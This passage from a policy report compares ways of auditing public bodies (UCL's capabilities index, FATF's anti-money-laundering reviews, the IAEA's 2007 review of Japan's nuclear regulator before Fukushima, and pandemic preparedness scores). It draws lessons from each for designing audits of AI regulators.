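Here pₒ is the share of criteria on which the auditors gave the same score, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. If they matched on 13 of the 22 criteria (59 per cent) and chance alone would produce 30 per cent, kappa would be about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa suits the Wheel better because it treats a gap between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between −2 and 2. A high kappa shows only that the auditors read the evidence the same way, and they may both be wrong about what it implies.

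### From companies to public bodies

UCL's index comes from business research. Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) tried to explain in *Dynamic capabilities and strategic management* how companies make money when technology changes quickly. They attributed a company's advantage to its distinctive ways of coordinating and combining its resources, which depend on its assets and history. A company's dynamic capabilities are its abilities to build and rearrange skills, inside and outside the company, as conditions change.

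Markets put pressure on companies to do this, but public bodies change mostly for political reasons. *Dynamic Capabilities of the Public Sector* (Kattel, 2022) adapts the idea by focusing on routines, an organisation's regular ways of doing things. Dynamic capabilities are routines that renew the other routines. Kattel divides them into sense-making (gathering and assessing information), connecting (building coalitions inside and outside the organisation) and shaping (setting a new direction and making it part of normal work).

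The UCL team places these abilities in a larger scheme. In Kattel, Mazzucato and colleagues, in *Public sector capacity matters, but what is it?*, public sector capacity has three connected layers. For an AI regulator they might look like this:

- **State capacity** covers the legal, financial and political conditions for action, such as the power to demand incident reports and the money to hire people to read them.
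- **Organisational capability** is the everyday routine that turns those conditions into work. Staff log each report, judge how serious it is and send it to the right team.
- **Dynamic capability** is the ability to redesign that routine, for example when AI agents start causing incidents that the reporting form has no category for.

A conventional audit of structure deals mainly with the first layer. The other two are harder to measure, and Kattel found almost no research on how to assess dynamic capabilities in the public sector. Studies of companies often use circular reasoning, inferring dynamic capabilities from a company's success and then using them to explain that success.

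Kattel therefore proposes six questions about routines, two for each type. An auditor would assess sense-making by asking whether the organisation keeps its idea of value broad and whether it deliberately uses several kinds of analysis. The questions about connecting are whether it maintains active networks and whether it involves outsiders throughout policy design. The questions about shaping are whether it develops its employees' core skills and whether new initiatives get managers' attention and resources.

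These questions came from three organisations that others admire, the UK's Government Digital Service, Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova and the city of Barcelona. The Digital Service created a career path for digital specialists in the civil service, an idea that would interest any AI regulator short of technical staff. But Kattel chose influential cases and drew on 48 interviews that mostly give insiders' views. Other organisations may have had the same routines and failed, and Kattel acknowledges that researchers need to study failures too.

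### The Public Sector Capabilities Index

UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose is developing the index with Bloomberg Philanthropies. Kattel names the five capabilities the index covers in *Dynamic Capabilities for Human Flourishing*. The city examples below come from *Restoring Public-Sector Capacity Where It Counts* (2025), a Social Europe article by Kattel and the economist Mariana Mazzucato. The last column lists what an auditor of an AI regulator might look for.

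| Capability | City example | Possible evidence at an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | Helsinki's strategy team uses live data to spot trends and model what might follow | A dated warning about a new capability, and a record of who received it |
| Adapting priorities | Cape Town compares yearly surveys of residents and shifts attention to weak services | Staff moved to a new risk, with the date and reason |
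| Building coalitions | Madinah brings departments and outside partners together to develop solutions | Joint tests with a security agency or a foreign institute |
| Learning and experimentation | Durham, North Carolina, asks staff for ideas and watches other cities for services to test | A trial of a new test method, including its failures |
| Reconfiguring delivery | Bogotá set up flexible teams, including an innovation lab and a delivery unit | A new team or procedure that has replaced an old one |

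*Assessing City Government Dynamic Capabilities* (Kattel, Mazzucato and colleagues, 2025), which presents the research behind the index, draws on 62 interviews with city, regional and national officials held between May and November 2024. The team dealt with more than 20 city governments in 11 countries and wrote case studies of 15 in six countries. It also spoke to academics, foundations and development banks. By October 2025 it had worked with more than 200 officials in 45 cities.

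The team planned to publish the first version of the index in late 2025. Kattel writes in *Assessing Dynamic Capabilities in City Governments* that the team has developed a four-stage assessment, meant to be both rigorous and practical for cities, and applied it to a sample of them. The next task is to turn the assessment into an index that could cover thousands of cities. The team's articles for general readers illustrate the capabilities with examples like those in the table but give no scores.

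Scaling up the city index will be difficult because the most informative evidence takes time to collect. A researcher can spend a day finding out why Bogotá's delivery unit works, but can't do the same for several thousand cities. An index on that scale would probably need questionnaires or existing data, and might end up only counting innovation units. Auditors can study each AI regulator closely because there are so few, but the small number also rules out reliable statistics on which capabilities matter.

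Bloomberg Philanthropies, the funder, also pays for innovation teams in many cities, including Durham, so it is helping to create a measure on which those teams may do well. The capabilities are reasonable, but an independent group should check that cities with such teams don't score higher simply for having them.

*The landscape of public sector capacity and capability frameworks, toolkits and indexes* (2024), from the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, reviewed 54 schemes and compared their funders, methods and evidence of influence and impact. Such schemes had multiplied over the previous decade, but few people had compared them or examined how useful they were to governments. If a government reformed its training because of a poor score, that would show that the score had influence, but not that it was accurate or that the reform improved performance.

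### Candour, fit and prediction

Both instruments depend on frank answers, which interviewees may not give. In the German study, officials in civil protection and flood protection were confident that they could carry out the measures their sectors needed, but Grothmann and colleagues suspected that some were giving the answers expected of them, avoiding blame or trying not to alarm the public. The civil protection assessment used only three interviews, so one overconfident official could have affected it considerably. Staff at an AI regulator would have similar reasons to reassure an auditor.

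Auditors can ask about specific events, because "What happened when you last disagreed with a finding?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Is your organisation open to doubt?" They can also interview former staff and developers, and compare their accounts with dated documents. Promising anonymity would make people more candid, but it would make the scores harder for a second team to check.

How the scores are used can affect how honest officials are. Klostermann and colleagues say that a low score should prompt a second look and a debate, not a conclusion that something is wrong. Officials risk little by being honest under those terms, but they have much less reason to be honest if a parliament uses the scores to set budgets or a newspaper uses them to rank regulators. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the Wheel for international benchmarking, and UCL wants its index to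 compare cities as well as help them improve. An auditor of AI regulators could publish the evidence and recommendations without an overall score, which would keep most of the practical value and remove the easiest way to rank regulators.

The criteria would need changes too. On the Wheel, "responsiveness" means responding to society, and none of the 22 criteria measures how quickly an authority acts. Room for people to improvise is valuable in a flood, but a developer that improvises to get around a safety test is not adapting in a healthy way. Cape Town's survey of residents would also be a poor model for surveying the companies an AI regulator supervises, since a regulator that never displeased them might not be doing its job.

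The most serious weakness is that nobody has shown that high scores lead to better performance. Klostermann and colleagues write that there is "no proof" that a maximum score on every criterion would lead to better adaptation, and they consider that people might adapt more easily where institutions are absent. Using several scorers and careful evidence rules can make the scores more consistent, but the only way to test whether they predict performance is to compare them with later events.

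The Dutch scores of 2009 are now old enough for such a check. Researchers could list what water and nature authorities have changed since then and how long each change took. The water authorities would probably do better, but Dutch water boards also levy their own taxes and have centuries of experience, so the difference might have little to do with what the Wheel measures. It would be fairer to compare instruments within Dutch water policy, such as the National Water Plan, which scored 28, and the "water test", which scored 12.

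## Anti-money-laundering reviews: separate grades for rules and results

An auditor can grade structure and ability on separate scales if one scale seems inadequate for both. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets international standards against money laundering (making the proceeds of crime look legitimate) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Since 2013, its reviews of countries, called mutual evaluations, have graded rules and results separately. Teams of experts, mostly from other governments, carry out the reviews.

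### The two scales

The grades for rules cover "technical compliance" with FATF's 40 Recommendations. A country should, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to keep records, and have a financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions and passes leads to investigators. The grades for results cover "effectiveness" on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether investigators use those leads and whether courts confiscate criminals' money. The wording below comes from FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance* (2022).

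| Rules: 40 grades | Results: 11 grades |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: achieved to a very large extent, minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: achieved to a large extent, moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: achieved to some extent, major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: not achieved or barely achieved, fundamental improvements needed |

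FATF treats the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory. "Moderate" sounds like a pass but is a failing grade.

In the previous round of reviews, which began in 2003, assessors included effectiveness in the compliance grade for each Recommendation. A middling grade could therefore mean either a flawed law or a good law that nobody used. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), an American Bar Foundation study of that round, argued that an assessment needs explicit objectives. The 2013 method set 11 objectives and graded them separately from compliance, so that a country could no longer do well just by passing laws.

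### From the visit to the grey list

Canada's latest review took 14 months. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), a team from six FATF members and one regional body spent three weeks in the country in November 2025. The team held more than 80 sessions with about 700 people from ministries, police forces, banks and other businesses. The final report is 400 pages long. FATF leads some reviews itself, and nine regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lead others. They all use the same manual.

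The country has to demonstrate that its system works, so it can show the assessors files that a team grading from public documents would not see. Much of the evidence is statistical. The team reviewing Canada found that federal police had used the financial intelligence unit's information in 94 per cent of their cases involving laundering or possession of criminal proceeds, according to The Tribune's *Canada must step up prosecution of complex money laundering cases*. Assessors also look at individual cases. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the American review cited TD Bank, which paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions promptly.

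FATF's members discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting. The June 2026 plenary adopted the Canadian report, which was published in September after a further check for quality and consistency. The governments that adopt a report know they will be reviewed too, which could make them either lenient or strict.

Afterwards the country gets a list of priority actions, usually with three years to complete them. A weak result puts it in "enhanced follow-up", which requires more frequent reporting. The grey list is much worse. It publicly names countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to correct them. Under FATF's 2022 criteria, a country could face a review for listing if it failed 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or three of the six most basic ones. It could also face a review for poor results, if it failed nine outcomes with at least two rated "low", or if six outcomes were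 rated "low". FATF has since revised the listing process to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk.

### How far apart the grades are

FATF's 2022 report covered 120 countries and territories. On average, 76 per cent of a country's compliance grades were satisfactory, but only 21 per cent of its effectiveness grades. (The report's summary describes the first figure as a share of countries, but its chart shows average ratings.) FATF members scored 85 per cent for compliance and 43 per cent for effectiveness, while countries that belong only to the regional bodies scored 73 and 14 per cent. On company ownership, 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws, but 9 per cent got a satisfactory grade for results.

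A country that amends its laws after a FATF review can get a better compliance grade within a few years. Part of the gap arises because the 76 per cent includes those upgrades, while the effectiveness figure uses only the original grades. For the first Recommendation, on assessing risks, upgrades raised the share of satisfactory grades from about 51 to 75 per cent. If the other Recommendations improved as much, the gap at the time of the visits would have been about 31 points instead of 55, which is still large.

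FATF began a new round of reviews in 2024. *AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF's revised methodology* (Dalip, 2022) describes changes including a six-year cycle, down from about ten years, and separate grades for financial and non-financial businesses. The separate grades have already revealed a difference that a combined grade would have hidden. In the first seven reports, which FATF (2026) lists in a table updated in May, six countries got satisfactory grades for banks and other financial firms, but only Singapore got one for non-financial businesses such as estate agents.

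Three more reports, on Türkiye, Canada and the United States, came out later in 2026. The table shows the number of satisfactory grades in each. Türkiye's grades come from Mondaq's *Türkiye's FATF 5th Round Mutual Evaluation Report Published* (2026), Canada's from Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), and the American figures from ABC Color.

| Country | Rules (of 40) | Results (of 11) |
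|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Türkiye | 38 | 3 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Canada | 36 | 6 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |

Overall, 91 per cent of the compliance grades and 55 per cent of the effectiveness grades are satisfactory. These figures don't show that the world has improved since 2022, because the countries and some of the outcomes are different. A country's compliance grades are a poor guide to its effectiveness grades. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, which with ten countries is indistinguishable from zero. The United States has the worst rules in the table and the second-best results. Its laws leave lawyers, accountants and estate agents largely outside the system, but its prosecutors and bank supervisors are very active.

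### Austria: good laws, few cases

Austria received only one failing grade for its rules, which concerned some duties of non-financial businesses, but it failed eight of the 11 outcomes. FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) summarises the findings of the IMF-led team that visited in June and July 2025. The table pairs some outcomes with a closely related Recommendation.

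| Subject | Rules | Results | What the assessors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who really owns companies | Largely compliant | High | Authorities get accurate information in time from a central register |
| Legal help to other countries | Compliant | Moderate | Cooperation does not fully match the country's exposure to organised crime |
| Financial intelligence | Largely compliant | Moderate | The unit lacks resources and has limited control over its budget and hiring |
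| Prosecuting laundering | Largely compliant | Moderate | Cases are few, partly because authorities interpret the offence narrowly |
| Confiscation | Largely compliant | Moderate | There are too few investigators and prosecutors |
| Supervising non-financial businesses | Largely compliant | Moderate | Supervision is fragmented and rarely leads to corrective action |

The grades in the rules column are nearly uniform, so they would hardly help a finance minister decide what to fix. The results column shows that the register works but the prosecution system mostly doesn't. Murphy (2026) adds in *Austria falling short in fight against money laundering, says global watchdog* that Austria had not yet punished any company for money laundering.

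The results review also found structural problems in Austria, which needs more investigators and an intelligence unit with more say over its money and staff. An inventory of posts might have revealed the same shortages, but not that they were holding up cases.

Austria went into enhanced follow-up but stayed off the grey list. Before the final report was published, Vienna.at's *Are We a Money Laundering Paradise?* reported that Austria had narrowly escaped listing. In the final report, Austria was one failing outcome short of the 2022 threshold, though it would also have needed two "low" grades and had none.

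### Pol's criticism

Ronald Pol, who studies both money laundering and policy outcomes, has made the most direct criticism of the grade for results. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), he argues that FATF labels activities and outputs as "outcomes". An outcome would be an effect on crime, such as less drug trafficking because traffickers find it harder to use their profits. If FATF's outcomes don't match what governments want to achieve, the new grade may divert effort from those goals. Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) calls the ratings simplistic metrics that can't assess outcomes.

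FATF's wording largely supports Pol. Eight of the 11 outcomes describe what authorities and businesses do, including understanding risks, cooperating, supervising, investigating, prosecuting and confiscating. Only three begin with an effect on wrongdoers, such as preventing terrorists from raising and moving money. The published summary bases Austria's "high" grade for preventing the misuse of companies on access to ownership information, and doesn't report whether criminals now use Austrian companies less.

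The American review counted 6,441 convictions of individuals for money laundering between 2021 and 2025, and more than $18 billion in recovered assets. Both totals could rise because the police improved or because there was more laundering to find. IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* raises the same problem with a multi-billion-dollar case that Singapore announced in August 2023, which could show that the controls worked or that they had failed to stop the scheme earlier. Some targets make this problem worse. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) calls for a sustained increase in prosecutions and convictions, which Malaysia would struggle to deliver if its controls deterred launderers.

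Pol also objects to how the grades affect governments. In the ACC Docket interview *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, Pol described "getting the FATF tick" as becoming the main aim of policy. Some evidence suggests that countries time their work to the assessors' visit. In a sample of 59 countries, FATF found that nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment within the year before the assessors arrived, and about a third of those had finished it in the last six months. For more than half the countries in the sample, this was their first risk assessment.

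This is less damning than it looks, because many of these governments might never have assessed their risks without a visit, and a last-minute document didn't necessarily earn them a good grade for results. FATF attributes many low grades to risk assessments so recent that governments had not had time to act on them. The two-grade system seems to have dealt with this kind of window-dressing fairly well.

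It is harder to establish whether different teams grade alike. FATF relies on a common manual, the plenary debate and the check before publication, but its table of grades includes no measure of agreement between teams. RUSI's *I Know it When I See it* calls effectiveness a "somewhat vague and nebulous concept", and the boundary between "major" and "moderate" improvements leaves plenty of room for judgement. Because only one team grades each country, nobody can be fully sure whether low grades reflect a strict team or a weak country. MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe body, gave Latvia ten satisfactory outcomes, while the IMF-led team gave Austria three. That gap may be entirely due to real differences between the countries. FATF could test whether teams grade alike by having a second team independently grade a few of the same outcomes.

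The scale is also uninformative for the poorest countries. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated "low", according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A government can improve for years and still receive this lowest grade.

### FATF's reply

FATF accepts some of the criticism of its reviews. In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), ministers noted "with concern" that not all countries had achieved effectiveness, and they promised to act. The 2022 report criticizes countries' "tick box" approach to new laws. FATF responded with the current round of reviews, which has a shorter cycle and more specific follow-up.

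FATF also defends the reviews by pointing to what governments have changed. Marcus Pleyer, then its president, wrote that the process was "clearly driving governments to change for the better". The share of compliance grades that were satisfactory had more than doubled from 36 per cent in 2012. More than 60 of the roughly 80 countries that FATF had publicly identified as weak had made the necessary reforms and left the process. Türkiye, which left the grey list in 2024, has raised its number of satisfactory compliance grades from 28 to 38 since 2019, but it still passes only three outcomes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review* reports that Türkiye's finance ministry took the new grades to confirm that the country had no strategic deficiencies.

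This is good evidence that the reviews change laws and institutions, but Pol asks whether they reduce crime. Cochrane (2022), in *Cost & benefit*, found strikingly little rigorous statistical study of the impact of anti-money-laundering work, and the criminologist Levi (2020) called for social scientists to assess it more. It is therefore unknown whether better effectiveness grades predict less crime, the outcome that matters most. Pol's argument is a stronger objection to calling the second grade "effectiveness" than to having a second grade. In Austria, that grade measured activity but still revealed weaknesses that 39 satisfactory compliance grades had not.

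### Applying the method to AI regulators

Separate grades for rules and results would suit AI regulators. The AI Office would do better on rules and the British institute on results, but a single average might give both a similar middling score.

Audits of AI regulators could easily copy this pairing of rules with results. For example, the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents, which would earn a high grade for rules. The matching outcome might be that the regulator learns of serious incidents promptly and acts on them. Since the Commission still lacked an overall picture of incidents in November 2026, an assessor could hardly grade that outcome above "moderate".

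Site visits would help even more than they do in finance, because so much AI oversight, such as the AI Office's dialogue with developers, happens in private. Assessors would need far fewer than 700 interviews. Publishing the report would let outsiders check the assessors' reasoning, although some findings about dangerous capabilities would have to stay in a confidential annex. Follow-up reviews should regrade results as well as rules. Otherwise, regulators would have the same incentive as the countries FATF assesses to improve their rules first.

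FATF's timetable would have to change for AI regulators. FATF's page on the American review dates the visit to March 2026, and the report appeared on 1 December. On the same schedule, a report on the American AI centre would have described it as it was before that year's upheavals. A six-year cycle would be far too slow, and even three years to correct a weakness is a long time when models change every few months. Short annual visits, with an extra one after a serious incident, would be more sensible.

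More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's 40 Recommendations, but governments have not yet agreed on what a frontier AI regulator should achieve. The EU wants developers to comply with a statute, while the American centre's mission has changed with the administration. Assessors could grade each body against its own stated aims, but that would make it easier for a body with modest aims to score well.

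Assessors of AI regulators also have few past cases to examine. The Tribune's *FATF says Türkiye strengthens illicit finance defences* reports more than 10,000 laundering prosecutions over five years and a backlog of more than 7,000, which a visiting team could consider. The AI Office's first four months of enforcement provide far less evidence. Assessors could supplement this record with exercises, for example by giving staff an invented incident report and timing their response.

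Comparing AI regulators would also be difficult. With 120 reports, FATF could see that nearly every country struggles with company ownership, so a poor grade there doesn't necessarily mean that a country is unusually careless. Only a handful of public bodies examine frontier models, and they do different jobs, so a review team would have to judge each body mostly on its own record. The people best qualified to assess one of these bodies often work for one of its partners, so the team would probably need former developers, academics and regulators from other industries.

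## Japan's nuclear regulator: an expert peer review before Fukushima

In June 2007 ten senior nuclear regulators from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power plants. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactor cores melted and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Investigators then examined NISA much more closely, and their findings can be compared with those of the 2007 review.

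### How the review works

The reviewers worked for the Integrated Regulatory Review Service of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that sets nuclear safety standards. A government asks for a review and agrees its scope, and Japan limited this one to nuclear power plants. The team's report, IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), sets out the steps:

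1. NISA assessed itself by answering a questionnaire based on the IAEA's standards.
2. In February 2007 a team of five checked the answers and chose a dozen topics for discussion.
3. In June the full team read documents, interviewed officials and industry representatives, and watched an inspection at a plant.
4. The team compared its findings with the standards. It made recommendations and suggestions for improvements that it considered necessary or desirable, and listed good practices that other countries could copy.

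A follow-up mission can return later to check progress, if the government asks for one.

The IAEA calls the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. The team gives no grades, and the IAEA asks readers not to compare how many recommendations different countries receive. The lack of grades may encourage candour, but it leaves outsiders without a clear verdict.

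The team had only four days for interviews and observation. It gave NISA a draft on the fifth day, and the two sides discussed it until the team presented its conclusions on the sixth. This let NISA correct mistakes, but also argue for softer wording before the public had seen anything.

### What the reviewers found in 2007

The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and listed 17 good practices. It praised Japan for continually updating its laws after incidents, which is a reason to be wary of measuring adaptability by counting revised rules. Japan had reorganised its nuclear regulators twice, after a radiation incident on a nuclear-powered ship in 1974 and an accident at a uranium-processing plant in 1999. According to the IAEA director general's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, these changes still left it unclear who was responsible for what.

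The reviewers judged NISA's independence generously. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and was attached to the ministry's energy agency, ANRE, which promoted nuclear power. The team nevertheless wrote that "NISA is effectively independent from ANRE" and suggested only that the law could reflect this "more clearly in future". Its main evidence was that the law required the minister to put safety first. The team described no case in which safety and promotion had conflicted and safety had taken priority. It also noted that NISA and the two commissions that gave opinions on its licensing decisions had never taken conflicting positions. This could mean that they settled their differences early or that the second opinion was a formality, but the team did not comment.

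Many of NISA's officials moved between METI's departments every few years. The reviewers called this "only a temporary loss of the expertise" and suggested different rotation patterns. They did not discuss how rotation might affect independence, although an official who expects to work next for the part of METI that promotes nuclear power has a reason not to upset it.

The team was more critical of inspections. The law allowed them only at specified times, and access at other times sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended giving inspectors the authority to inspect at any time. It also observed that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan.

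The review's most important observation was that Japan had no legal rules for severe accidents, meaning those worse than a plant is designed to withstand. The IAEA team explained that there were none because "Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures". Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily, and the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. The team's list of five high-priority matters included better relations with industry but not severe accidents or inspectors' access.

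### What investigators found after the accident

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission that held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

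The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions to reduce the risk, and did not publish or keep records of its assessments. NISA had also told operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The commission obtained evidence of that exchange only by using its legal powers, after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

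NISA was also slow to enforce new earthquake guidelines from 2006. It required operators to check their plants against the guidelines by June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved its deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake came, the company had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down.

The commission blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It attributed the capture partly to a lack of expertise, though the 2007 team had praised NISA for maintaining "high technical competence". The IAEA's 2015 report puts more emphasis on a widespread belief, which regulators did not challenge, that a severe accident was unthinkable. Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies. Stricter rules on contact with industry can reduce capture but do little to change a belief that regulators sincerely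 share with the companies.

The 2007 team thought NISA "seems to direct and overrule operating organizations" instead of listening to them, which is almost the opposite of capture. The team suggested building more trust. NISA may have been strict about technical details but lenient about anything that might stop a reactor, which would explain both impressions.

Capture is also hard to detect because it can look like good communication. NISA's director general met the presidents of power companies, and the reviewers called the programme that included these meetings best practice. An auditor can learn more from disputes, for example by comparing the first draft of a costly rule with the final version, or by listing the deadlines the regulator let companies miss.

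### What a better audit could have seen

Some of these weaknesses were visible in 2007, while others appeared only later.

| Weakness | Evidence available in June 2007 | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The organisation chart | Accepted NISA as effectively independent |
| Measures against severe accidents were voluntary | The regulations | Noted the gap and made a suggestion |
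| A tsunami could black out Fukushima Daiichi | NISA and TEPCO staff knew, but NISA kept no records | Did not mention tsunamis |
| Flooding could disable emergency power | A leak at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 had entered a room with emergency power equipment | Did not mention the leak |
| TEPCO did not finish its earthquake checks on time | None, as the deadline was in 2009 | Could not have known |
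| Operators lobbied hard to slow new rules on severe accidents from 2010 | None yet | Could not have known |

It would be unfair to expect ten visitors to pick out tsunamis from all the hazards a nuclear plant faces, and Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake as large as the one in 2011 credible off Fukushima. But the team could have asked more generally which serious hazards NISA had learned about in the past two years and what it had ordered operators to do about them. An honest answer in 2007 would have included the tsunami risk and the fact that NISA had ordered nothing in response.

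When planning the visit, the IAEA and NISA had considered including local governments and non-governmental organisations among the interviewees, but the final programme had neither. It did include the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the lobby group that the National Diet of Japan's commission later blamed for helping to block safety rules. Talking to the industry was reasonable, but the review team had little opportunity to hear from people who thought NISA was too close to it.

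Later accounts made the 2007 review sound tougher than it was. The review team accepted NISA's independence and asked only for clearer legislation, but the Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on regulatory independence in 2007 as it did after the accident. The IAEA's own 2015 report says the team suggested that Japan needed regulatory requirements for severe accidents, but the original suggestion was weaker. Anyone who tests an old audit against later events should therefore use its original wording.

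### Nobody came back to check

No follow-up mission took place before the accident, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan noted that the government had not applied for one. The Society contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the nuclear regulator responded to an inadequate safety review by commissioning outsiders to examine the agency, then acted on their advice. The IAEA found that the 2007 suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts in this area" in Japan. That is slightly too harsh, since the Diet commission found that regulators had begun to favour binding rules by 2010, but Japan still had no such rules when the tsunami struck.

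A strong earthquake hit the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on 16 July 2007, 18 days after some of the reviewers had visited it, which gave them a good reason to return. The IAEA sent a separate mission to examine the plant, but the report on NISA, issued that December, does not discuss the earthquake. A follow-up mission in late 2009 or 2010 could have asked what NISA had learned from the earthquake, and would probably have found that TEPCO had missed the June deadline. That finding might not have prevented the accident, because NISA already knew about the delay and had tolerated it. But NISA would have had to explain the delay to people outside Japan's nuclear establishment.

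The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012, took over duties that several bodies had shared, and introduced binding rules on severe accidents in 2013. Its first IAEA review, in January 2016, was much larger than NISA's. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff spent 12 days on it. According to the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), the review included research reactors, waste and radiation sources as well as power plants.

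According to the IAEA (2016), the team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. It also found that the problem with inspections remained after the Fukushima accident and the replacement of the regulator. According to Claims Journal (2016), Philippe Jamet, who led the team, described the inspection framework as "very complex and very rigid", and a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team acknowledged that the IAEA had raised the issue in 2007 but Japan had never acted.

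This time the follow-up mission had a deadline of four years, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reported in 2016. The NRA set up an office to prepare a new inspection system and work on changes to the law, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *The IRRS Mission in Japan*. The follow-up team arrived on 14 January 2020, just inside the four years, according to IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020). The team concluded that Japan had strengthened inspections but had more to do on transport safety and on protecting workers from radiation, World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reported.

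The first review had no follow-up, and its criticism led to no action for more than eight years. The second review made the same criticism and did have a follow-up, and reform came within four years. The follow-up was not the only cause, since the accident had made reform much easier politically. But the inspection system was still rigid when the 2016 team arrived, more than three years after the NRA was created, so the second review and its deadline probably helped.

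### Three conditions for reviewing AI regulators

Peer review would suit AI regulators, whose work few outsiders understand, but the Japanese case suggests three conditions.

The reviewers should be qualified and independent of the industry that the regulator oversees. This is harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear power. Japanese power companies had no obvious influence over a Finnish or Canadian regulator, but the British and American AI institutes rely on access that OpenAI and Anthropic grant voluntarily. A British reviewer who criticised the American centre for being too lenient with those companies could endanger the British institute's own access. Reviewers from other industries would avoid this conflict and would also help catch risks that regulators in the same field overlook. TEPCO's accident plans ignored the possibility that several reactors might fail at once, but foreign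 nuclear regulators were unlikely to object because this omission was typical internationally.

Reviewers also need access to whichever staff and files they choose. The IAEA team noted that NISA had no formal system for employees to raise concerns internally, so private interviews with junior staff were especially important. At an AI regulator, reviewers should talk to testers without their managers present, and to former staff and critics. They should also read the correspondence on a few contested cases, such as a warning that the regulator softened after a developer objected. Reviewers can't force anyone to hand over documents in a voluntary review, so a government or parliament should order the regulator to cooperate before the review begins.

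Finally, the first report should set a date for a follow-up that the regulator can't decline. The gap should be about a year, as with FATF-style reviews of AI regulators, not four. Each recommendation should go to whoever can carry it out. The 2007 team told NISA to ensure that inspectors could inspect at any time, but the law limited when they could inspect, and only the Diet could change it. If an AI institute needs a legal right to test models before release, the recommendation should go to the legislature, and the follow-up team should ask legislators what they did about it. If the government renames or replaces the institute before the follow-up, as happened to NISA, its successor should inherit the recommendations and the follow-up date.

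## Pandemic preparedness scores: the test of COVID-19

COVID-19 tested almost every country, and most already had a score for how well prepared they were. Researchers could therefore check the predictive validity of those scores across more than 170 countries, whereas the Fukushima accident tested only one review of one regulator. No other field in which auditors grade public bodies has been able to do this on the same scale.

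### Two ways to score a country

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Governments volunteer for the evaluation, and outside experts check the results. The JEE covers 19 technical areas, such as laboratories and immunisation, and scores each indicator from 1 (lowest capacity) to 5. WHO designed it to help countries find their own gaps, so it has no official ranking. Other organisations have ranked countries by converting the results into a "ReadyScore" out of 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an average ReadyScore of 54, with Canada highest at 93.

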